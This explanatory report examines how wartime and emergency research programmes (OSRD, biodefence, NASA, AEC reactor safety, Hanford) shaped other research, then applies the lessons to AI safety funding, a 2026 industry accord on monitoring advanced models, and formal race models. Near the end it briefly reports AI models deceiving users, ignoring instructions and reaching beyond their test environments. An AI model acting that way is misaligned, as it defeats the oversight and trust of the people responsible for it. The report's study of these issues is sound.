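Gross and Sampat wanted to know whether OSRD, the wartime research office, had a lasting effect on what Americans invented. They divided the country into clusters, each pairing one county with one field of technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they worked out what share of the patents filed from 1941 to 1948 came from OSRD-funded work. If inventors in a cluster filed 200 patents and OSRD had paid for 20 of them, the share was 10%. The economists then followed the clusters from 1930 to 1970, using this equation:

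ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect accounts for places that always patented more than others, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes in patenting from year to year. The coefficient βₜ measures how far clusters with a larger OSRD share had pulled ahead by year t, compared with 1930. It did not rise before 1940, as it would have if OSRD had chosen places that were already pulling ahead.

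Patents in the OSRD clusters jumped during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew until at least 1970. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to their pre-war levels. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. Middlesex County, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, was an extreme case. Its electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, dropped soon afterwards, and climbed back to ten times the pre-war level by 1960.

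Gross and Sampat think this growth happened because the war brought enough inventors and firms together in one place to attract others. Established local companies patented more, companies from elsewhere moved in, and new ones started up. The wartime inventions explain little of the growth, since most of it came from patents that did not cite OSRD patents and from firms that had not worked for OSRD. Continued government research doesn't explain it either, because clusters with little of it after the war gained about as much as clusters with a lot.

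The gains were very uneven. In a longer draft of *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) found that they came entirely from counties already in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s, and mostly from electrical and electronic technology. Invention nationwide shifted in the same direction. In the fields where OSRD had been most active, American patenting after the war was over 40% higher than British and French patenting would suggest.

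Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia complained during the war that OSRD was giving too much to big companies and a few universities. Nearly half of its money went to MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology. Gross and Sampat conclude that Kilgore was right to worry about concentration, although they can't say whether a more even distribution would have served the war effort as well.

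### The wartime medical committee

OSRD's Committee on Medical Research spent only about $21 million, or roughly $400 million in 2024 prices. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) studied what this spending produced, using records of the committee's 590 contracts.

When the committee began work, nobody could make enough penicillin to treat a single patient. By 1944 American firms were growing enough of it from mould to meet military demand, and in 1945 there was enough for civilians too. The committee had initially expected more from making penicillin chemically, but that project failed despite considerable spending.

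The committee's malaria programme identified and synthesised more than 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute for quinine, which the Japanese invasion of Java had cut off. The troops ended up using an existing drug, atabrine, which the committee showed how to use safely. The programme also studied chloroquine, which came too late to help in the war but became a very important malaria treatment soon afterwards.

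American soldiers became much less likely to die of disease. In the First World War, disease killed about as many of them as injuries did, and in the Second it killed about one for every fourteen who died of injuries. *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2025) attributes only part of this change to the committee.

To measure the longer-term effects, Gross and Sampat sorted 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared subjects that had received committee contracts with those that had not. They analyzed subjects that scientists had barely studied before the war, such as antibiotics and steroids, separately from well-established ones.

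The committee's support had a large effect on little-studied subjects. From the war until at least 1970, the number of papers published each year in these subjects was 50 to 100% higher than before the war, relative to unsupported subjects. Both basic and clinical research grew, even though the committee had wanted practical results. The established subjects grew quickly during the war but slowly lost their lead, and by 1970 they were back to about their 1940 level. They were already growing before the war, so it is harder to attribute their wartime growth to the committee. Some of the new interest was brief, as with malaria drugs, where the number of papers surged during the war and then fell.

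War might have drawn scientists to these subjects even without contracts. To check this, Gross and Sampat looked at military medical problems in the First World War, when the government had no comparable research programme, and found little sign of a similar rise. This is useful evidence, though chemists and biologists in 1918 also had far less to work with. Their main result held after they allowed for later NIH grants.

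Drug companies also benefited. In the 1950s, the types of drug that the committee had supported yielded one or two more new products a year than other types, and antibiotics don't explain all the difference. At the peak, companies with wartime contracts launched about one more new drug a year than their competitors, and their patents began to cite scientific papers much more often. The list of drugs begins in 1940, so it's impossible to tell from it whether these companies had already been better at finding drugs. Pfizer, at least, had no such head start, since it was a chemical manufacturer known for citric acid and joined the penicillin project because it understood fermentation. After the war it used what it had learned to become a leading drug developer.

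New knowledge reached ordinary doctors after a few years. By the early 1950s, a standard medical textbook's coverage of the committee's subjects had grown 20 to 30% more than its coverage of other subjects.

### What did the war displace?

Nobody seems to have counted the civilian projects that scientists dropped or never started. The US government had funded hardly any research outside agriculture before the war, so there was little public money to divert. Researchers were scarcer than money, and by autumn 1941 OSRD's work already involved most of the country's leading physicists. Even some weapons research had to wait, as OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which its leaders regarded as weapons for a later war.

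A 1935 press release gives some idea of what government medical scientists would have studied in peacetime. NIH had just received an extra $1 million, and its priorities included cancer, heart disease, leprosy and Rocky Mountain spotted fever. Few of the subjects on its list became military priorities. Research on the others may well have slowed during the war, but the list does not show by how much.

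The studies of patents and papers can't settle what happened to civilian fields because they measure gaps between fields. Suppose two fields each produce 100 papers a year, then some scientists move from one to the other and the counts become 120 and 80. The larger field is now 50% ahead, although the total is still 200. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this problem in their work on patents. A lead for the OSRD clusters could come from new inventions, from inventors who moved there, or from both.

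Clusters with little OSRD funding produced fewer patents after the war, possibly because companies moved their research to places that had received more. American inventors may also have lost a little ground to foreign inventors in the fields where OSRD had been least active.

However, American medical research as a whole grew rapidly after 1945, following years of stagnation. That growth would be hard to explain if wartime subjects had merely taken scientists from other fields. Most likely, civilian research lost a good deal for several years, including students who never finished their training, and many fields later recovered or grew. The long-run gains are much better documented than the wartime losses.

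### Biodefence after 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Congress responded by greatly increasing the budget for research on biological weapons. Much of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that also funds most of the agency's work on ordinary infections. NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004.

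A group of 758 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of NIH in 2005, complaining that biodefence was depriving other research on microbes of money. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. The table shows the microbiologists' counts of NIAID grants in two periods, corrected for the periods' different lengths.

| Subject of grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change | Change at the same yearly rate for five years |
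|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

Model microbes are species that scientists study to learn how bacteria and other simple organisms work in general. The letter's signers received or reviewed NIH grants, so they knew the field well but also had money at stake. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own scientists then made a similar complaint.

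NIAID rejected the charge in its reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It argued mainly that the biodefence money was new. It said the administration had decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on this research, and if NIH had not received the money, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would have.

NIAID also objected to how the microbiologists had counted grants. Their second period was eight months shorter than the first, which exaggerated the declines. They had included grants from only four review panels, although 21 panels handled NIAID's applications on bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 did in 2004. They had also searched grant summaries in a public database, where a word such as "plague" can appear in projects that don't study plague.

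### Testing both counts

A simple correction for time still leaves substantial declines, but the choice of panels could matter more. If scientists began to send their applications to newer panels, the original four would have awarded fewer grants even if the field was healthy. NIAID's chart of bacterial physiology grants from all the panels shows a marked rise from 2003, but it combines biodefence grants with others, so it can't show whether research on harmless model bacteria was growing or shrinking.

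NIAID's claim about money can be tested against its own accounts. The grants here are research project grants, the usual kind for a scientist's laboratory. The 2005 figures are estimates.

| Year | Non-biodefence budget, $ million | Biodefence budget, $ million | Non-biodefence grants | Biodefence grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,744 | 33 | 3,168 | 82 |
| 2001 | 1,999 | 42 | 3,242 | 95 |
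| 2002 | 2,153 | 187 | 3,398 | 190 |
| 2003 | 2,445 | 1,162 | 3,478 | 491 |
| 2004 | 2,542 | 1,600 | 3,376 | 741 |
| 2005 | 2,646 | 1,658 | 3,280 | 887 |

NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by 52% in five years, slightly more than the 50% growth in non-biodefence funding across NIH. This is strong evidence against a broad diversion of money from NIAID's other research. It does not rule out smaller transfers, and the White House budget office reportedly had NIAID take $233 million from existing grants to obtain an anthrax vaccine.

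The number of non-biodefence grants fell by 6% between 2003 and 2005, though it was still higher than in 2000. NIAID blamed rising costs and a flatter budget. The average grant did become 16% more expensive in those two years, while the money for non-biodefence grants rose by only 9%.

None of this disproves the microbiologists' narrower complaint. NIAID's non-biodefence total includes AIDS, malaria, allergies and much else, so it could easily grow while research on model bacteria shrank. NIAID also reported that in 2004 it funded 25.9% of biodefence applications and a similar share of the others, 23.5%, but the second figure is also an average over many fields.

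Biodefence and civilian research also overlapped. NIAID's priority list had more than 50 organisms, including those that cause tuberculosis, salmonella and influenza. Its spending on salmonella research nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2004, largely because of biodefence money. So research on some of the diseases that the microbiologists listed as important to public health was gaining from the programme they criticised. Biodefence money also paid for studies of anthrax and plague that general microbiology funds had previously covered, which freed those funds for other grants.

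In May 2005, NIH (2005) presented its own figures on bacteriology grants and repeated that Congress had added the biodefence money, not redirected it. NIH found the grants by keyword search in the same database that NIAID had called unsuitable for complex comparisons two months earlier. Miller, in *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, put the two sides' data together and found them inconclusive.

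The published data support NIAID on the total amount of money but don't show how much basic bacteriology lost. A good test would follow every NIH grant on model microbes, from all review panels, over periods of equal length, and track how many bacteriologists switched to biodefence. Some were tempted, and Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* begins with one of them, Patricia Kiley, who studied how bacteria sense oxygen and was wondering whether to switch. In its reply, NIAID addressed the worry about researchers moving to biodefence. It did not deny that they were moving, but said they would still be adding to knowledge of infectious disease.

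### The race to the Moon

NASA was a civilian agency, but Congress created it in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and its Moon programme was a contest with a military rival. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of all federal spending. Politicians still cite the programme as proof that a big public research effort can make a whole economy more inventive.

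Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested this with data on manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. NASA hired companies that were already good at relevant work, and those companies might have grown anyway. To deal with this, the economists used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a country needed to get into space. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had those skills. NASA money was likely to go to these places whatever else was happening in the local economy.

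Space industries in those counties grew 35 to 50% more than others in employment, output and capital. Other industries in the same county did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The companies became larger without becoming much more productive. In *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association interview with the two economists, Whalley adds that the effects were not much bigger by the early 1990s, when the effects of inventions that spread slowly should have begun to show.

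Kantor and Whalley estimate that each dollar NASA spent added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 30-cent estimate should be treated with caution, since Kantor and Whalley (2023), a draft of *Moonshot*, put it at $1.60. In both the draft and the final version, Kantor and Whalley found no sign of new technology spreading to nearby firms.

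The draft also contains some evidence of displacement, as inventors in space industries moved from other places to the counties with NASA work. The economists calculated that this movement was too small to make the national effect much different from the local one.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Fieldhouse and Mertens, whose estimates of high returns on civilian research get much of their precision from the years of NASA's growth. They could both be right, because a comparison between counties can't easily detect a benefit that reaches every county equally, such as better computer chips. Kantor and Whalley also looked only at manufacturing, which leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories, and services such as satellite communications and weather forecasting. But universities accounted for only 1.7% of the people working on NASA projects in 1965.

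Kantor's explanation is that the Moon programme mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. He and Whalley argue that people should judge such a programme by how much they value its goal.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Programme | Source of money | Closeness to civilian uses | Release of results | After the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD weapons research | Mostly new | Close in electronics, distant in explosives | Much of it after the war | OSRD closed, but several laboratories survived |
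| Wartime medicine | Mostly new | Very close | About 2,400 scientific papers | NIH took over the open contracts |
| Biodefence | Mostly new, with some reported transfers | Close for tuberculosis, distant for smallpox | Grant-holders normally published | The budget stayed high |
| Moon race | New | Distant for most spacecraft parts | NASA had a legal duty to share its findings widely | The budget shrank quickly |

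New money paid for most of the work in all four cases, so it can't explain why some programmes helped civilian fields more than others. But it made governments less likely to openly cut other research.

Open results probably helped in medicine. Across two studies, Gross and Sampat count 2,463 scientific papers from all of OSRD's contracts and 2,438 from the medical ones, so nearly all of the papers came from medical research, which received a small part of the budget. But electronics also flourished after the war, and the government had kept many electronics inventions secret until then. NASA was fairly open, but Kantor and Whalley found few benefits for other industries, which had little use for designs such as a lunar module's.

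Closeness to civilian needs fits the cases better. Hospitals wanted penicillin as much as the army did, and companies could sell electronic components to broadcasters and computer makers as well as to the air force. But four cases are too few to be sure, and the economists measured different outcomes. Gross and Sampat mainly counted patents and papers, while Kantor and Whalley looked at factories' output and productivity. A county could produce many more patents without its factories becoming more efficient, so the contrast between radar and the Moon race may be smaller than it looks.

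The programmes also ended differently. OSRD's scientists went back to universities and companies, or stayed in the new laboratories, when both the government and industry wanted more research. About forty open medical contracts became the core of NIH's system of outside grants, which soon gave scientists much more freedom to choose their subjects. Employment at NASA and its contractors fell from about 411,000 people in 1965 to 52,000 in 1988.

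Biodefence funding had no clear end. NIAID expected to spend almost exactly as much on biodefence in 2006 as in 2005, and could use the money for new threats such as SARS as well as for anthrax. That flexibility helped scientists who studied dangerous microbes much more than those who studied harmless ones.

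## What happens to safety research when another programme comes first?

The best-documented case is American nuclear power between about 1965 and 1975. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It gave priority to the breeder, a reactor that turns common uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. Meanwhile, the AEC's research on the safety of ordinary reactors shrank and fell years behind. The breeder was a civilian project with no military deadline, which limits the comparison with a military race, but the records show unusually clearly who moved the money and why.

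### The loss-of-coolant accident

American companies were building light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows down neutrons, keeping the chain reaction going. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes as steam, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel goes on producing heat. This heat is only a small percentage of the reactor's normal output, yet it is enough to melt the fuel. An emergency cooling system has to flood the core with fresh water before that happens.

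Until the mid-1960s the AEC assumed that the thick containment building around a reactor would hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melted. Then manufacturers began to design much larger reactors. NRC's *Reactor Safety*, part of an official history of the AEC as a regulator, reports that a task force concluded in 1967 that containment might fail after a meltdown. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a working reactor under accident conditions.

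The AEC already had plans for a suitable test reactor. In 1963 the Phillips Petroleum Company, which ran research for the AEC in the Idaho desert, began a $19.4 million project called the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*, operators planned to break an 18-inch coolant pipe on a small reactor in the winter of 1968, withhold the emergency water and study the melting fuel.

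In 1967 the AEC changed the aim to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown, and Phillips rescheduled the first tests with a nuclear core for 1971. By early 1970 the AEC expected the main nuclear tests to start in late 1974. The first one took place in December 1978, according to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety. By then American utilities were running about 70 nuclear reactors.

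### One division with two budgets

In November 1964 the AEC put Milton Shaw, an engineer from the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, in charge of reactor development. A year later, at Shaw's urging, it made the breeder its highest-priority reactor programme (Holl, Anders and Buck, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1986). Shaw's division also controlled the money for safety research. The AEC's regulatory staff, who had to decide whether reactors were safe enough to license, had no research budget of their own.

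The table shows federal spending on the breeder reactor and on all other civilian nuclear fission work. Safety research was only part of that other work.

| Fiscal year | Breeder, $ million | Other civilian fission, $ million | Breeder's share of federal energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 132.5 | 144.6 | 37% |
| 1970 | 144.3 | 109.1 | 40% |
| 1971 | 167.9 | 97.7 | 41% |
| 1972 | 237.4 | 90.7 | 45% |
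| 1973 | 261.5 | 94.8 | 42% |

The Vietnam War contributed to the squeeze on reactor safety research. As the costs of the war and of new social programmes rose, the White House budget office looked for savings elsewhere. It asked why spending on safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. It refused the large increases the AEC wanted, though it did not insist on a cut.

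Shaw then had to divide a tight budget. Spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Spending on breeder safety reached $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in 1970. These figures suggest that much of the money cut from light-water safety research went to breeder safety, although utilities were years away from ordering breeders in large numbers.

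Some people in Idaho suspected that Shaw was also taking LOFT's money for breeder development. A reporter for Science, whom several researchers would meet only in secret, published similar allegations in 1972. The NRC history confirms the shift of funds within safety research but is more cautious about its effect on LOFT. LOFT's own allocation rose slowly, and tight budgets may not have been the main reason it was late. Phillips had managed the project badly, the new aim required a new design, and Shaw imposed strict quality standards.

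The AEC suspended or ended several of the smaller experiments around LOFT for lack of money, and its Idaho contractor laid off researchers. In early 1971 a senior AEC adviser, Stephen Hanauer, learned that eight of the twelve people working on LOFT's supporting research would lose their jobs within months unless more money arrived.

*Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971), the minutes of a meeting with the AEC's outside safety advisers, the ACRS, shows how little influence the regulators had. Hanauer said that the regulators had recently needed Shaw's division to redirect just $100,000 to safety work, and that the division had not been fully responsive until the need became unmistakable. One of Shaw's officials estimated that less than $1 million a year directly supported the regulatory staff, and said the division did not feel obliged to maintain a "sufficient" safety programme.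 The division expected its light-water safety spending to fall eventually to about $5 million a year, with industry adding a similar amount.

### What the small tests found

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a model reactor with an electrically heated core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

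The model was a poor copy of a power station. It had a core nine inches high and one cooling loop, while a commercial reactor had a 144-inch core and two to four loops. With only one loop, the water was more likely to bypass the core. So although the tests showed that the engineers' methods of predicting emergency cooling performance were unreliable, they didn't show that the cooling would fail in a real reactor.

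Around the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the metal tubes around the fuel might swell by more than 100%, which could block the flow of water. Industry tests had put the limit at 60%. The tubes tested at Oak Ridge also became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers believed they would survive any temperature up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C).

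The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet while its staff studied them. It did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it until two of its members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The Washington Post published the story on 26 May 1971. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, then asked the budget office to restore safety money and got $2 million, although a senior colleague thought the agency needed an extra $30 million to $40 million.

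On 19 June the AEC issued interim rules, including a temperature limit of 2,300°F for the fuel tubes. A few plants would have to cut power, by as much as 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida. The AEC had hurried the rules out partly to avoid delaying the more than fifty plant applications under review. In December, however, the licensing board for the Indian Point II reactor in New York refused to grant a licence without more information on emergency cooling.

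### Shaw's side of the argument

Shaw believed the way to protect the public was to prevent accidents through good engineering and reliable back-up systems. He thought filming a meltdown that should never happen was a waste of money. He also thought a test reactor with faulty pumps or pipes would produce useless data, because nobody could tell whether the emergency system or a bad part had caused a failure. By his count, a nuclear plant needed as many as 5,000 engineering standards, and professional bodies had written only about 100 specifically for reactors.

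This was a reasonable view, but the standards delayed LOFT. Some suppliers refused to bid for its parts, and construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970. Idaho's engineers asked why a short experiment in an empty desert needed parts good enough for a submarine.

Shaw was also doing what his superiors wanted. The AEC's commissioners and the congressional committee considered the breeder essential to the country's future energy supply, and President Nixon endorsed it in June 1971. Reactor manufacturers agreed with Shaw that existing designs were safe enough, and some complained that LOFT was using up money and people without making progress.

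Later evidence partly supported their confidence. By the end of 1982 LOFT had completed 43 nuclear and non-nuclear tests, and those on large pipe breaks showed that the official method for calculating such accidents was cautious. The reactors had a larger safety margin than critics had feared in 1971. But Shaw could not have known this when he cut the research that might have established it.

Rofer (2015) makes a much harsher judgement in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* Rofer, a chemist who worked in the Los Alamos reactor division when the AEC shut it down, argues that continued research could have led to changes that prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. That is hard to establish. The Three Mile Island accident began with a small leak through a stuck valve, which the operators misunderstood, while LOFT's designers had concentrated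 on large pipe breaks. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the power for the cooling systems.

### Giving safety research its own division

The AEC's public hearings on emergency cooling lasted 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript and ended with a stricter temperature limit of 2,200°F. In 1973, while the hearings were under way, the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, created a separate Division of Reactor Safety Research and took safety research away from Shaw, who soon left the agency. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2011) records that Herbert Kouts, a reactor physicist, became the division's director.

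Funding improved immediately after the reorganisation and LOFT began to move faster, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Endowment of Uranium*. The reorganisation probably helped, since safety research no longer had to compete with the breeder for one manager's support. But public pressure for more safety research was also at its height, so it is hard to tell how much the new division would have achieved with less pressure.

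Congress went further in October 1974 and split the Atomic Energy Commission in two (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own research office, regulated reactors, and another agency developed them. Congress ended the main demonstration project for the breeder reactor in 1983, after costs had risen and prospectors had found more uranium.

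### Why safety research loses

In this case, few groups both wanted safety research and had the money for it. The regulators wanted results but couldn't pay for them. Manufacturers could pay, but they thought the work unnecessary and argued that the AEC should pay to answer questions it had raised itself. Shaw's superiors wanted progress on the breeder, which light-water safety tests did not advance.

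Safety results also came late. A breeder programme can report a finished design or a completed building every year, but a safety experiment may produce nothing useful until it is over. By then engineers have settled the designs it was meant to inform, and changing them is expensive. The slower the research, the easier it is to say that it will come too late to matter, as manufacturers said of LOFT in 1969.

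When safety research finds a problem, it can delay the organisation that paid for the work. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would take $50 million to fix. The expected cost to the programme's manager is $6 million. If an unfixed flaw would have a 5% chance of causing a $5 billion accident, the test would save the public $25 million on average. But little of that saving would appear in the manager's budget or before the manager's next review, so even a manager who cares about safety might put the test off.

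Any programme, including a military one, could face these incentives if its managers control both budgets. But a military race usually brings in new money, whereas the AEC was dividing a tight budget. Managers of a weapons programme would also usually have more reason to care about safety research, because it would concern their own products and staff, while the research the AEC neglected concerned companies' reactors. On the other hand, a secret programme has no public licensing boards, and reporters and outside critics may not find out about a bad result for decades.

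### Health protection at Hanford

The Hanford plutonium works is a good military case to study because the government later released many of its records. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project spent heavily on protecting Hanford's workers from immediate radiation injury. It hired doctors and physicists, set daily exposure limits and measured workers' doses. This helped production, since sick workers would have slowed the plant down and might have exposed its purpose.

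People living nearby got much less protection. Spent fuel contains radioactive iodine, which escaped through the chimneys when workers dissolved the fuel to extract plutonium. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing the fuel for an extra 40 days would reduce that radioactivity to one thirty-second. But waiting delayed the plutonium, and in 1945 Hanford did not wait long. A government-funded study in the 1990s estimated that the plant released more than 700,000 curies of this iodine, most of it in 1945; the Three Mile Island accident released about 15.

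Hanford's health staff knew about the problem, and after the war managers stored the fuel for longer, which greatly reduced the releases. In December 1949, however, Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, releasing roughly 8,000 curies, because the military wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The public learned the scale of Hanford's releases in 1986. A later federal study of more than 3,000 people who had lived nearby as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, though the doses were hard to reconstruct.

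Research on long-term harm to workers had a problem similar to LOFT's. In 1964 the AEC hired Thomas Mancuso, of the University of Pittsburgh, to study deaths among nuclear workers. He declined to announce early on that the data showed no harm, and the AEC's successor agency ended his contract in 1977. Officials cited his approaching retirement, but his supporters suspected he was being punished. Mancuso and two colleagues then reported extra cancer deaths among Hanford workers. Other researchers disputed their methods, and later studies of the same workers found much weaker evidence of harm. In 1990 the Energy Department agreed to hand most of its research on workers' health to the federal health department.

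Hanford resembles the reactor case fairly closely. Protective measures that kept the plant running got money quickly, while measures and studies that could delay production or embarrass the agency did not. The remedy in both cases was for another organisation to take over the research, but this happened seventeen years later for Hanford than at the AEC.

### Who pays for AI safety research?

AI safety research covers two kinds of work that budgets often combine. One is security, which protects models from theft and from tampering or misuse by outsiders. The other is research on behaviour, which investigates why models deceive users, ignore instructions or break into systems without permission, and trains them not to. A state in a technology race has an obvious reason to pay for security, because a stolen model helps its rival, but a less immediate reason to pay for research on behaviour,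 especially when the results might delay a model's release.

No government publishes a complete total for either kind of work. The table gives announced figures for some of the main funders. These figures cover different periods, and several date from before 2026, so they show only the rough scale.

| Funder or programme | Announced money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million a year | Both |
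| The Alignment Project, led by the UK institute | about £27 million by early 2026 | Behaviour |
| Safeguarded AI, from the UK research agency ARIA | £59 million over several years | Behaviour |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | Both |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million in its first awards, in 2023 | Behaviour |
| Open Philanthropy, a private funder since renamed Coefficient Giving | about $40 million offered in 2025 | Behaviour |

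Even with overlapping amounts counted more than once, the total is less than $300 million. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would give the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group about ten times that in additional money alone.

The UK institute and the US center both test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The UK institute still pays for research on how models behave, and OpenAI has contributed £5.6 million to its Alignment Project.

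The NSF programme was small, and part of its money came from philanthropists. It would be hard to expand under the president's 2027 budget request, which would cut the NSF's funding by more than half. DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, has one project to test how enemies might attack AI on the battlefield and another to work out mathematically when an AI system can be trusted. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led programme on understanding and controlling AI models but did not specify a budget for it.

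Companies probably spend far more on safety research than governments do, since they have the models, the chips and most of the specialists. But they seldom publish what they spend on it, and the same executives usually control both safety research and capability research, the work of making models more powerful. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling future AI systems. In May 2024 both leaders of the team doing this work left, and the company disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Former staff told reporters that the company had never delivered the promised share. OpenAI continued safety research in other teams, so its total safety spending may not have fallen. Outsiders could not check whether it had kept its promise, because it had not published a budget.

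### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord on controls for the most advanced AI models. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company developing such models should have four layers of control:

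- systems that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord covers model behaviour as well as security. Its monitoring covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but companies are also supposed to stop their models from hacking into systems on their own. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

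Reuters reports that administration officials met company representatives on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will set up their monitoring. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

If the companies keep to this, safety researchers, unlike Shaw's light-water researchers, will have people inside the company who need their results. A board committee may find an auditor's warning harder to ignore than one from junior staff. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump described it only as morally binding. It also sets no minimum for safety spending, so a company could hire an auditor and still use nearly all its chips for capability research.

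The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October and named after his preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and to consult companies, religious organisations and the public.

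The task force therefore has to promote AI and protect people from it, much as the AEC did with nuclear power. The announcement did not mention a research budget, and none of the members it named runs a civilian science agency. It is too early to tell how the task force would handle a conflict between the two aims.

### Anthropic's training delay

Companies can also give safety work more time. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

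Unlike a promise of money, the delay holds back capability work directly. However, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, some of which may make later models more powerful. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would put off dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to fix problems that would be harder to fix after training. Amodei did not say in his announcement how the extra effort would be divided between security and alignment.

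## How do formal models of a race divide resources between speed and safety?

A manager who controls the budgets for both speed and safety may put off safety research even without a rival. A race adds another reason to delay it, because the compute and staff used for safety could instead help the programme finish sooner. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built mathematical models of this choice. They specify who is competing, what each competitor can do and what it could gain. Then they usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The results follow from the assumptions, most of which nobody has tested on a real race.

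### The basic race

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

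A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures hostility between teams. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.1. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.5. Losing to A would give B only 0.4 (half of 0.8), so B would cut its safety and win. To prevent this, A has to lower its own safety level to 0.6. B could then win only by going below 0.3, which would give it no more than the 0.3 it gets by losing. B therefore has no reason to go that low, so A wins, and the probability of a disaster is 40%.

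In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were 1 in this example, A's safety would fall to 0.3 and the probability of a disaster would be 70%. If e were 0.3 or less, A could be completely safe.

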